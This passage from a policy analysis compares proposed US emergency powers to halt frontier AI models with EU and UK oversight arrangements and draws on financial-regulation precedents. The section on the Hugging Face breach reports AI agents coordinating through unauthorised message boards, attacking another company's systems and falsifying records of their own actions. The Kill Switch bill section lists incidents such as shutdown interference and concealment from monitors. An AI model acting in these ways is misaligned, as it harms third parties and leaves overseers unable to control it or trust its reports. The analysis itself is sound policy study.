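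The Secretary could issue a narrow order that blocks only certain users or uses, or that lets a developer keep a model running as long as specified safeguards stay in place. Each order must state what would cause the Secretary to lift it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by retraining the model slightly and changing its name.

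### Provisional and final orders

The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary view of the evidence, before making the full finding. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait, but must explain why in writing and give the developer that chance soon after the order.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary then has up to seven days to replace the provisional order with a final one. If the developer asks on the tenth day and the Secretary decides on the fortieth, only five days remain before the provisional order lapses.

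The Secretary cannot issue a final order while the hearing decision is pending, or after the provisional order has lapsed. If the department moved too slowly, it would therefore have to let the model restart, and could impose another provisional order only on materially different facts. This protects developers from a Secretary who delays on purpose, but the public would bear the risk if the delay came from a shortage of staff.

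A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding for each renewal. The bill sets no limit on renewals, so an order could keep a model off the market for years. The Secretary must lift an order early if the developer meets the order's conditions or the danger passes. A developer can apply for this at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

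### Checks on the Secretary

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer all the information behind it. The bill does not define the phrase. Federal contracting rules use it as the standard for suspending companies suspected of misconduct, and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts read it the same way here, the Secretary would not have to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not. The Secretary or a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary also conducts the hearing, so the developer would be asking the department to reverse its own order.

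Only one trial court, the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could review an order. It could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, and either side could appeal its ruling to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for Washington. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. Using a single court avoids contradictory rulings from around the country and lets its judges gain experience with AI evidence.

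No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the provisional order lapsed with no final order, a court might never examine whether the evidence justified it, even if the order had cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars. Commerce lifted its export order against Anthropic after 18 days, and no judge would review the facts behind a provisional order that ended as quickly.

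Congress would probably be the first outside body to see an order. The Secretary would have three days to send a copy, with the reasons, to the commerce and judiciary committees of both chambers, and seven days to report the end of any order. The committees would also get a report every six months on how the Secretary had used the power. They could question the Secretary but could not lift an order themselves. The public would see less, because the Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders.

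If a developer defied an order, the Attorney General could ask the district court for a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Someone who deliberately broke an order could also face a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. In the civil case, the developer could not argue that a final order was invalid. It would have to challenge the order separately and comply in the meantime.

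### One official with a monopoly

Section 8 would also define a task and let only one official perform it. Under its exclusivity clause, no one in the federal government, including the President, could limit a developer's work on a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through an emergency order. Any such action outside section 8 would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it.

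This prevents overlap, so a developer would know whose orders it had to obey, and Congress would know whom to question about a late or unjustified halt. But the bill provides only that the Secretary "may" act. If the Secretary ignored a real danger, officials at the NSA or the Department of Energy could do little more than try to persuade the Secretary. The President could press or replace the Secretary but could not use another agency's powers instead.

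The monopoly depends on the official's reason for acting, which is easier to disguise than the action. If Commerce Secretary Lutnick issued another export order like the one against Anthropic, he could argue that he was keeping a model from foreign military intelligence, not responding to an imminent catastrophe. The clause covers actions taken "in substantial part" for the forbidden reason, so a court could look beyond his stated explanation, but it would need evidence of his and his staff's actual reasons.

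The clause might also obstruct ordinary law enforcement. Suppose an AI agent attacks a city's water system, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation wants to seize the developer's servers. Seizing them to collect evidence of a crime would probably be lawful, but seizing them mainly to prevent mass deaths looks much more like a restriction that only the Secretary of Commerce could impose. Congress could avoid this by adding an exception for criminal investigations and cyber defence.

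### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under Lieu and Moran's bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could halt a model, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order.

This power depends on a "covered incident" that has already happened. The bill lists four kinds:

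- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment of the system's abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Some of these incidents are much less serious than the catastrophe that section 8 requires, and three don't require actual harm. But DHS would have to wait for one of them to occur before it could act. If tests showed that a well-behaved model could help someone build a biological weapon, the Secretary of Commerce could act under the FRONTIER bill, but DHS could not.

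The bill excludes events during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether that would exclude the Hugging Face breach, which started inside a test. The bill also covers only companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Section 8 has no revenue requirement and extends to models that a developer uses only internally. DHS could, however, update the definitions of covered companies and systems in Lieu's bill by rule, while the FRONTIER bill allows the Under Secretary only to raise its thresholds.

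Under Lieu and Moran's bill, DHS would have to require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut it down. The FRONTIER bill has no equivalent. The requirement is useful because an emergency order achieves little if the developer cannot carry it out. According to Rep. Lieu's office, the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Even if it did, developers could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

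A DHS order would have no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting it. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider and would have to obey the order while it waited. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would have 60 days from the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it, so it could reach a court much sooner than under section 8. DHS would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

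Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials were far more likely to misuse this power than to stop an emergency with it. He also feared that companies would treat meeting the government's requirements as safe enough and stop trying to exceed them. His first objection is stronger against this bill than against section 8, because a power with no time limit and no duty to lift an order is easier to abuse. He offered little evidence that misuse would be more common than successful use, and no federal official has yet had such a power.

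Neither bill had passed by the start of December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Lieu also wants his bill passed before this Congress ends. If it fails, he will be well placed to reintroduce it, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair in November (Broadband Breakfast).

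### If Congress passed both bills

Suppose both bills become law as introduced. A commercial model then attacks electricity companies while hiding its actions from its developer's monitoring. On the same day, the Secretary of Commerce issues a provisional order and DHS orders a shutdown.

| | Commerce order | DHS order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Present or impending risk of a catastrophe | Concealment that has already happened |
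| First challenge | Ask for a hearing by day 10 | Ask for reconsideration within 48 hours |
| Department's answer | Within 30 days | Within 5 days, with silence counting as refusal |
| Court | District court in Washington, after a final order | D.C. Circuit, by day 60 |
| End of order | Day 45, or 90 days after a final order unless renewed | No date |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

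The developer's lawyers would have two days to prepare one challenge and ten days to prepare the other, probably while its engineers were still working out what the model had done. If the developer won against DHS in the D.C. Circuit after three weeks, the model would still stay off under the Commerce order, which no court could yet review on the facts. If the developer defied both orders, it could owe $30 million a day, assuming one violation of each order.

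Restarting the model might be harder than stopping it. The developer could fix the fault and get the Commerce order lifted by meeting its conditions, but DHS would have no matching conditions and no duty to agree. Each department could blame the other for keeping a repaired model offline, or for letting a dangerous one restart.

The exclusivity clause might resolve the conflict by making the DHS order unenforceable. Under that clause, no other law can grant this power unless it expressly refers to section 8, and Lieu and Moran's bill does not. DHS would answer that it had acted on a past incident, not an imminent catastrophe. That defense would give DHS a reason to leave its most serious fears out of the written explanation.

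It could also matter which bill Congress passed first. One Congress cannot stop a later one from changing its laws, so if the DHS bill passed second, DHS could argue that Congress had meant to create an exception to Commerce's monopoly. Two courts might have to decide this, because the FRONTIER bill would send a developer's claim that an action was unauthorised to the district court, while the DHS bill would send a challenge to a DHS order to the D.C. Circuit. Congress could prevent the dispute by adding a sentence that states which order prevails.

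### Penalties an agency imposes itself

The bills differ on who sets a fine. The Attorney General would have to ask a court for penalties under the FRONTIER bill, while DHS could assess its own after giving the company notice and a hearing.

The Supreme Court made the DHS method riskier in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors. One of its in-house judges heard the case, and the agency imposed a $300,000 civil penalty. Six Justices held that Jarkesy had a right to a jury under the Seventh Amendment, which protects jury trials in many civil cases. They reasoned that the penalty was meant to punish him and that the accusation closely resembled fraud, which juries have judged for centuries.

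Agencies can still impose some penalties in-house after *Jarkesy*. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court let the government fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury, because Congress had created new safety duties unlike traditional legal claims. The *Jarkesy* majority distinguished that case without overruling it. DHS could argue that a duty to obey an AI shutdown order is just as new. A developer would reply that a penalty of $20 million a day is plainly a punishment, and the majority called the type of remedy "all but dispositive".

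Later rulings depended partly on whether a company could still get a jury trial before it had to pay. In 2025 one federal appeals court threw out a $57 million FCC penalty against AT&T for mishandling customers' location data. Two others upheld similar penalties against Verizon and T-Mobile, partly because a company could refuse to pay and get a jury trial when the government sued to collect. The Supreme Court took up the disagreement in 2026. The DHS bill looks vulnerable on either view because it does not provide for such a trial. DHS could avoid the problem by using another clause to refer a violation to the Attorney General, who would sue.

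*Jarkesy* concerned money penalties, so it does not prevent an agency from ordering a halt. A US statute can fairly safely let an official halt a model and leave the fine to a court, as section 8 does. The jury might still have little to decide, because the developer could not contest the validity of a final order in the penalty case. The jury would consider whether the developer had disobeyed the order, not whether the model had been dangerous.

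### Corrections and fines in the EU

The EU's AI Act separates corrective measures from penalties but gives the Commission power over both. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may request that a developer reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk in the EU. The Commission can first hold talks with the developer and, if the developer offers suitable safety measures, make them binding.

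Much of the force of a request under Article 93 comes from the fines in Article 101. The Commission may fine a developer that deliberately or negligently ignores a request, breaks its duties under the Act, withholds information or refuses access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER bill, a developer would have to violate an order for 60 days to risk $600 million in penalties.

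The Commission can demand a correction without proving that the developer was at fault. Before imposing a fine, it must prove intention or negligence, send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. This is a fuller review than a developer gets of a decision to restrict its model, where judges mainly consider whether the Commission acted lawfully.

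Keeping both powers in one institution reduces the risk that an official finds a fault and then waits for someone else to act. It also means the Commission judges its own accusations. The Commission does not appear to have fined a frontier developer or asked one to withdraw a model since its powers over them took effect in August 2026.

### State attorneys general as a second holder

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, elected directly by voters in most states. The President cannot fire or direct state attorneys general, so it is useful to give them an enforcement task as well, in case the federal official who holds it refuses to act.

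Under the July FRONTIER bill, a state attorney general who opted in could sue over many of the same violations as the federal government, including a missing safety framework or a late incident report. The state would normally have to notify the federal Attorney General first. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, so a report that arrived 20 days late could cost a developer $20 million. The bill does not specify whether several states could each collect the full amount for one late report or would have to share it.

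The federal Attorney General could join a state's case or, in practice, take it over by suing the developer. Once the federal government sued, no state could start a case under the Act over the same violations, and the court would pause any state case already under way. That case could resume only if the federal one ended without a binding decision on the merits. This would spare developers from fighting the same case in several courts. But a lenient Attorney General could sue for a small penalty and reach a binding settlement, which would leave the state's stricter case permanently paused.

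How well this second holder worked would depend on who opted in. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats gained attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November 2026. The new attorneys general may be more willing than their predecessors to sue when a Republican administration does not, but frontier AI cases also require money and technical experts. States could share both by suing together, as they have often done against drug and tobacco companies.

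States also enforce their own laws. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan's November revision would preserve state laws that are more protective. A developer could therefore face both a federal and a state case over one incident. The July bill's rule for pausing cases would not help the developer, because it covers only suits under the federal Act.

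State attorneys general could not enforce section 8, because the bill leaves emergency orders to the Secretary of Commerce and suits over them to the federal Attorney General. But the exclusivity clause binds only federal officials, and the July bill's ban on new state obligations covers transparency, auditing and incident reporting without mentioning halts. A state might therefore pass its own emergency law, or its attorney general might ask a judge to restrict a model under existing public nuisance law. The developer would argue that the state was interfering with the federal system. If the developer lost, a state judge could keep a model out of that state even after the Secretary had decided to leave it running everywhere.

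## Powers defined by task: the case for them and where accountability fails

Supporters of functional specification, in which the law describes a task without naming who performs it, think that giving one agency all the power over frontier AI would create a bigger problem than it solves. It could stop a state judge and a federal secretary from reaching opposite decisions about the same model. But supporters doubt that a legislature can pick the right agency for a technology that changes every few months. Much of the expertise is also in agencies that Congress created for other purposes.

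### Tasks that outlast agencies

Governments rename, split and abolish agencies, but the work usually remains. When Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, someone still had to license reactors. Because the commission would no longer exist, the drafters had to describe its power by task, and they transferred its "licensing and related regulatory functions" to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

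An open grant can also still apply when a technology spreads to new fields. President Trump used the Defense Production Act in March 2020 to have the Department of Health and Human Services get ventilators built, and President Biden later used it to have the Commerce Department collect reports from AI developers. Congress did not have to name a new agency either time. But a president who can choose which agency holds a power can also leave the power unused, and the reporting scheme lost its basis when Trump rescinded Biden's order.

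The argument from expertise is strongest for the worst dangers. The NSA has experts on cyberattacks, the Department of Energy's laboratories have experts on nuclear weapons, and health agencies have experts on dangerous viruses. A new AI office would have to recruit or borrow such experts. If a statute assigned each test to the agency that knew most about the danger, that agency could use its existing staff and classified records.

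### One set of powers for every agency that qualifies

In *Proposing the CASC* (2023), Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, designed a detailed scheme of this kind for the United States. He began with the decisions that algorithms help make about people's lives, such as who gets a job, a mortgage, a flat or medical treatment. Different agencies already regulate these fields, but they often lack the legal means to examine the software.

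Under his plan, Congress would define two powers once and give them to every key regulator. To find out how an algorithm works, an agency could issue an administrative subpoena, a demand for records that needs no judge's approval in advance. It could then write binding rules for algorithms with an especially large impact. Brookings' *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation* calls this category the Critical Algorithmic Systems Classification, or CASC. Each agency's rules would be limited to its existing field, so a housing regulator could write rules for software that screens tenants but not for software that screens job applicants.

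The plan would avoid years of argument over a new regulator. FedScoop's *A new idea for AI regulation would give more authority* described it as a deliberately imperfect solution, because an ideal one would require a massive overhaul.

Engler's method suits an algorithm with a known use much better than a frontier model. A single frontier model can screen tenants, write malware and tutor children, and before its release it may have no users. If a flaw from its training made it deceive people, the housing and labour regulators would each see a problem in their own field, but neither would have a clear duty to examine the model itself. Agencies could also leave their new powers unused.

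### Britain's existing regulators

Britain chose a looser version of the same idea. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, to AI in their own fields. It did not create an AI regulator or give existing regulators new powers. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 regulators have remits that touch on AI.

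Some regulators think they can manage with this arrangement if they cooperate more closely and get more funding. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

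The cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights disagreed. Its report of 14 September 2026, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, called the legal framework fragmented and hard to navigate. Existing laws apply mainly when somebody uses an AI system, so they place most of the responsibility on users and little on the developer. No regulator can test a system before its release or block the release if the system poses an unacceptable risk.

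Witnesses also described confusion among people harmed by AI. Several regulators have overlapping roles, so someone who suspects that software treated them unfairly may not know where to complain. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* also describes a gap. Ofcom, the communications regulator, said that misinformation or discriminatory content online would fall outside its remit unless it was criminal, and its responsibility for AI chatbots is unclear. The same system can therefore have both overlaps and gaps, even for a single complaint.

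The committee recommended a single independent body that could test AI systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, order a system off the market and provide remedies to individuals. It also wanted Parliament to put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing and require developers to submit powerful models to it for testing. Both bodies would then have a legal role in testing, so even this plan for a single regulator would need a clause dividing the work between them.

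Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that one body covering every sector could lack the specialist knowledge to understand how hospitals or law firms use AI. This objection is strongest against having one body write the rules on how AI is used. It is much weaker against having one body test frontier models, because health and legal regulators would need the same rare engineers to do that testing.

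The committee's findings about legal powers are solid, since anyone can check whether a statute allows a regulator to stop a release. Its evidence on how much harm the gaps have caused is thinner and is mostly testimony. The government's reply was due on 14 November. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without commitments.

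### When nobody takes the task

The EU's AI Act is the largest example of defining a task without naming who will carry it out. It required the 27 member states to choose their national supervisors by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most governments were behind schedule a week before the deadline.

Member states caught up slowly. By March 2026 the European Commission's list of single points of contact covered only eight countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In June the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted nine countries that had named both of the required types of authority. Another 12 had made a partial choice or proposed one, and six had named nobody.

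Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek news report relaying a Politico count, reported 16 late countries in November. Ten had made only provisional choices, and six had no authority: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia. On that count, 11 countries had finished the job 15 months after the deadline. The two trackers differ on Hungary, which the Future of Life Institute lists as having chosen a minister by decree in 2025, so even specialists can struggle to establish who holds the task.

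The delays may have lasted so long because choosing an AI supervisor often requires a new national law, a budget and an agreement between ministries that may be competing for the role or trying to avoid it. By June, in contrast, all 27 governments had met the Act's requirement to list the bodies that protect fundamental rights and might need to see documents about high-risk AI systems. Those bodies already existed and already protected those rights.

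Estonia's digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, explained her country's delay by saying that the EU had been amending its AI laws and that Estonia could decide after its next parliament convened. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* also reports that she would prefer a central EU authority. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against governments that are late.

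Some governments that met the deadline later found they needed a central body. Ireland first gave the work to 15 existing bodies. On 30 July 2026 it announced a national AI Office, which is the single point of contact and gives the other authorities access to technical experts, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*. Irish regulators still oversee their own fields, but each no longer needs a full team of AI engineers.

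EU legislators have also centralised some of the work themselves. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, made the Commission's AI Office responsible for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's model. The office also became responsible for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities kept responsibility for certain sensitive uses, including those in law enforcement, border control, the courts and banking.

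Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the Omnibus as "more cosmetic than real" and thinks it mostly gave Brussels more time. That criticism fits the postponed rules for high-risk systems better than the transfer of tasks. Before the transfer, a national authority without AI engineers might have had to judge a chatbot whose underlying model only the AI Office could inspect. Supervision of frontier models never depended on the governments that were late, because the Act gave it to the Commission from the start.

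### Two examiners for the same bank

Even when every holder is in place and applies the same rules, two holders can reach different results. American banking provides unusually good evidence of this. State-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and for many of them the two alternate examinations at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months.

Both examiners rate the bank on the same scale, from 1 (soundest) to 5 (most troubled). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used the rotation as a natural experiment. Comparing state-supervised banks with federally supervised ones could mislead, because different kinds of bank might prefer each supervisor. Under the rotation, both supervisors examined the same bank in turn on a fixed schedule, so any systematic difference between their ratings probably came from the examiners.

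Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners then raised ratings more often, which partly offset the federal downgrades. Banks also changed their behaviour or their accounts depending on who examined them. Under federal examiners, they reported worse loans, larger capital cushions against losses and lower profits.

Agarwal and his co-authors found that state examiners gave more weight to the local economy, and that differences in resources explained part of the gap between state and federal ratings. They did not find that state examiners were lenient to win jobs at the banks. Where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, banks failed more often and repaid less of the government aid they had received. This does not prove that leniency caused the failures, but it makes it hard to treat the two sets of ratings as equally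 good.

Bank examiners have a common scale and decades of experience with failed banks. Two bodies judging whether a developer's safety framework was adequate would have neither, so their verdicts would probably differ more than the examiners' do. A careful definition of the task would narrow the difference but not remove it, because the people applying the definition would still have different priorities.

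### Firms that choose their supervisor

A company can exploit such differences if its decisions determine who supervises it. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 allowed one American company to own banks, insurers and securities firms, and divided their supervision by activity. Bank regulators continued to supervise banking, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) most securities business, and the states insurance. The Federal Reserve supervised the parent company of a banking group, but Congress told it to rely as far as possible on the other regulators' reports and limited its right to examine the firms they supervised.

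The Act named the regulators, as in the "functional" systems that the Group of Thirty described. It is therefore evidence about dividing supervision by task, but not about leaving open who holds the powers. The Act also left the owners of savings banks under a different agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS).

American International Group (AIG), then one of the world's largest insurers, opened a small savings bank in 2000. That made the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which mainly knew mortgage lenders, the supervisor of a group that grew to about $1 trillion in assets. Another AIG unit sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. By mid-2008 the unit had promised to cover losses on roughly $440 billion of debt.

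These contracts worked much like insurance, but the law did not treat them as insurance, so state insurance commissioners did not supervise the unit. A law passed in 2000 had also barred the SEC and the futures regulator from regulating most swaps. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion to prevent its collapse, and the government's total commitments later reached about $182 billion. John Reich, then head of the OTS, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that as late as that September he had "no clue" how large AIG's liability was.

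Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in 2009 that AIG had "exploited a huge gap in the regulatory system". This is only partly right, because the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had legal authority over the parent company and could have asked about the swaps. But the OTS was a small agency that did not understand the business. The law made it responsible for AIG because the group owned a savings bank, which made up a tiny part of the group.

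AIG may not have opened the bank to get the OTS as its supervisor. Countrywide, then the largest US mortgage lender, chose its supervisor more directly in March 2007, when it gave up its national bank charter and moved to the OTS. Fees from supervised firms funded the OTS, so it gained income when a large lender joined and stood to lose income if one left. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, found that banks received more favourable ratings after they switched, which is consistent with supervisors competing for banks. After the crisis, Congress abolished the OTS and divided its work among three other agencies.

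Frontier developers might make similar choices if a model's intended use determined which agency supervised it. A company could describe a model with strong hacking abilities as a general office assistant, and so avoid the agency that knew most about hacking. Congress could make this harder by letting the agency, not the developer, decide which description fits. The risk would be greatest if an agency were funded by developers' fees, since losing one developer could cut its income by a large share.

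### The problem of many hands

When several holders share powers, each can blame the others after a failure. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), and he rejected two common answers. One puts all the responsibility on the person at the top, who may have known nothing and had no real control. The other blames everyone in the organisation, or the organisation as a whole, which spreads the guilt of those who did most of the damage to people who did none. He wanted forums to ask instead what each official had contributed and whether ignorance or pressure excused it. Ignorance is a poor excuse if the official should have found out. An official who only gave advice can also share the responsibility if others could be expected to rely on that advice.

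AIG's collapse shows both the problem and the limits of his answer. State commissioners could say that the swaps were not insurance, and the Federal Reserve could say that Congress had put AIG under another agency. The OTS had no such defence. In March 2009 its acting director, Scott Polakoff, accepted that the agency shared the responsibility. By then taxpayers had committed the money, and Congress could not learn from the agency's admission who would supervise the next company that fell between categories.

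In a 2014 article, Thompson turned to prevention and proposed holding particular people responsible for an organisation's design, including how it assigns responsibility. If AI powers were defined by task, a named official could be required to publish a list of every task and its holder, and to report any task without one. That official would answer for a gap even though nobody yet held the task.

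### The Hugging Face breach as a test

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 tested how well existing American powers cover frontier AI, since Congress had passed no law putting one body in charge. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that METR, an AI research organisation, found that more than 1,200 agents meant to work separately had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack. Some agents had also altered the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained faked commands, although the faking was on a small scale.

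Several public bodies had powers that might have applied. The table lists the main ones and what each is publicly known to have done about the breach.

| Body | Could it demand information? | Could it order a halt? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No, it could only receive reports | No | Nothing under SB 53, since the state considered the incident below the reporting threshold |
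| State attorneys general | Yes, when investigating a breach of state law | Only through a court | No reported lawsuit |
| Commerce Department | Arguably, under the Defense Production Act | Only by stretching export controls, as it did with Anthropic in June | No reported order |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Only in narrow circumstances | No | No reported demand |
| Federal Trade Commission | Yes, about unfair or deceptive business practices | Only through a court | No inquiry publicly tied to the breach by early October |
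| FBI and Justice Department | Yes, with a subpoena or warrant in a criminal case | Indirectly, by seizing servers or going to court | No reported charges |
| Senate subcommittee on disaster management | Yes, if senators authorised a subpoena | No | Sent OpenAI a letter with 16 questions |

Most of these bodies could have obtained information on some ground, but none had a simple power to order OpenAI to stop. Their powers depend on exports, deception, crime or national defence, so an official would first have had to fit the breach into one of those categories. Criminal law fits badly because the main federal hacking statute punishes intentional or knowing conduct. Prosecutors would have to show what people at OpenAI knew rather than rely on what the agents did.

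The public demand for answers came from a body few people would have expected, a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. Its chairman, Senator Josh Hawley, opened an investigation on 9 September, about eight weeks after the attack. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he asked for documents and answers by 1 October and called it "reckless" for OpenAI to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

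Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, separately called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models' safety, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). He asked the company because those agencies had no general right to the information. If they had had that right, he could have asked the agencies why they had not used it.

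Much of what the public knows about the agents' conduct came from an inquiry that OpenAI allowed. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. They looked mainly at events between 7 and 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. Hawley complained that the researchers could not question the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity and that OpenAI had redacted important details. METR accepted no payment for the work, but it had no legal power to demand more information.

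Judged by Thompson's questions, many of the officials involved have good excuses. California's emergency office did not write SB 53's threshold, and federal cybersecurity officials could not give themselves a power to inspect models. The legislators who left those limits in place bear more of the responsibility. A forum can still ask the Commerce Department why it restricted Anthropic's models within three days of a release but reportedly issued no order after a real intrusion. The department could answer that export law was a doubtful basis for the earlier restriction.

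If Congress had defined the power by task, telling the President to choose a body to investigate intrusions by AI systems, he could have chosen one in July without a new law, but he could also have chosen none. Engler's plan would have helped less, because an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers is not making a decision about hiring, housing or credit, and no sector's regulator would clearly have had to act.

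Giving broad powers to a named body might not have been enough either. The European Commission gained its power to demand access to frontier models on 2 August, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). OpenAI said an internal research model not intended for release was mainly responsible for the breach. The AI Act largely covers models that companies put on the EU market, so OpenAI could have argued that the Commission had no power over this one.

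### When overlap works as insurance

Defenders of task-based powers can reply that, with a single named agency, nobody else could have acted if that agency misread the statute, lacked money or had a leader who sympathised with the industry. Sharing the powers among several bodies gives the public more than one chance that someone will act, as long as those bodies do not all rely on the same evidence or leave the work to each other.

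The bank examinations support this reply more than they first appear to. If only state examiners had visited, nobody would have noticed their leniency, because there would have been no federal ratings to compare with theirs. The rotation also partly protected against this leniency. Federal examiners went to the bank themselves, formed their own view and could lower a rating without the state's consent, and banks could not choose which examiner came next. However, state examiners could later raise the rating again.

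In American mortgage lending, the federal government removed a second holder of a power. In the early 2000s several states passed strict laws against predatory loans. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted those banks from most such laws, on the ground that it supervised them itself. In *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis*, Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2012) compared loans by exempt lenders with other loans and found that the exemption raised the risk of default on some types of loan in states with strict laws. Other things were changing in the mortgage market at the time, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that the states had been preventing some bad loans that the federal regulator allowed.

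AIG had many supervisors but gained little from them, because their tasks hardly overlapped. A state commissioner who examined an AIG life insurer had no reason to examine the unit that sold swaps. A legislature that wants one supervisor to catch what another misses therefore has to give at least two bodies the right to examine the same risk.

For frontier AI, the hardest condition to meet is separate evidence. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through its own systems and announced it before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's agents, so the victim provided a check that did not depend on the developer. After that, METR, the senators and the press relied heavily on what OpenAI chose to show them. A second agency would have added little without the power to question OpenAI's engineers and test the internal model.

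## Powers defined by agency: the case for them and where accountability fails

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials at half a dozen public bodies could each explain why stopping them was another body's responsibility. Supporters of naming the agency in the statute want Congress to have one official to summon. If the head of an AI agency had the power to inspect OpenAI's internal models and had not used it, senators would know whom to question, and that person could not blame another agency.

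### One body to question, staff and fund

Concentration also helps with expertise. If forty engineers are divided evenly among eight agencies, each agency has five, and one that loses two may have to stop testing. A single agency with all forty can lose two and keep testing. Legislators can also see what the work costs, because it appears as a single line in the budget. The agency's records also accumulate in one place, and staff who examined a developer's last three models can check whether the company kept the promises it made about the first.

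In Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued for a specialist agency. He feared that an existing regulator would treat AI as an add-on to its older duties. The agency he proposed would publish a report on a harmful practice and set a deadline for dealing with it. A group from industry, civil society and government would then draft a code of conduct, which the agency would edit, approve and enforce. OpenAI's Sam Altman had just asked senators to introduce licensing, but Wheeler was more doubtful about that idea because a licence protects the companies that already have one.

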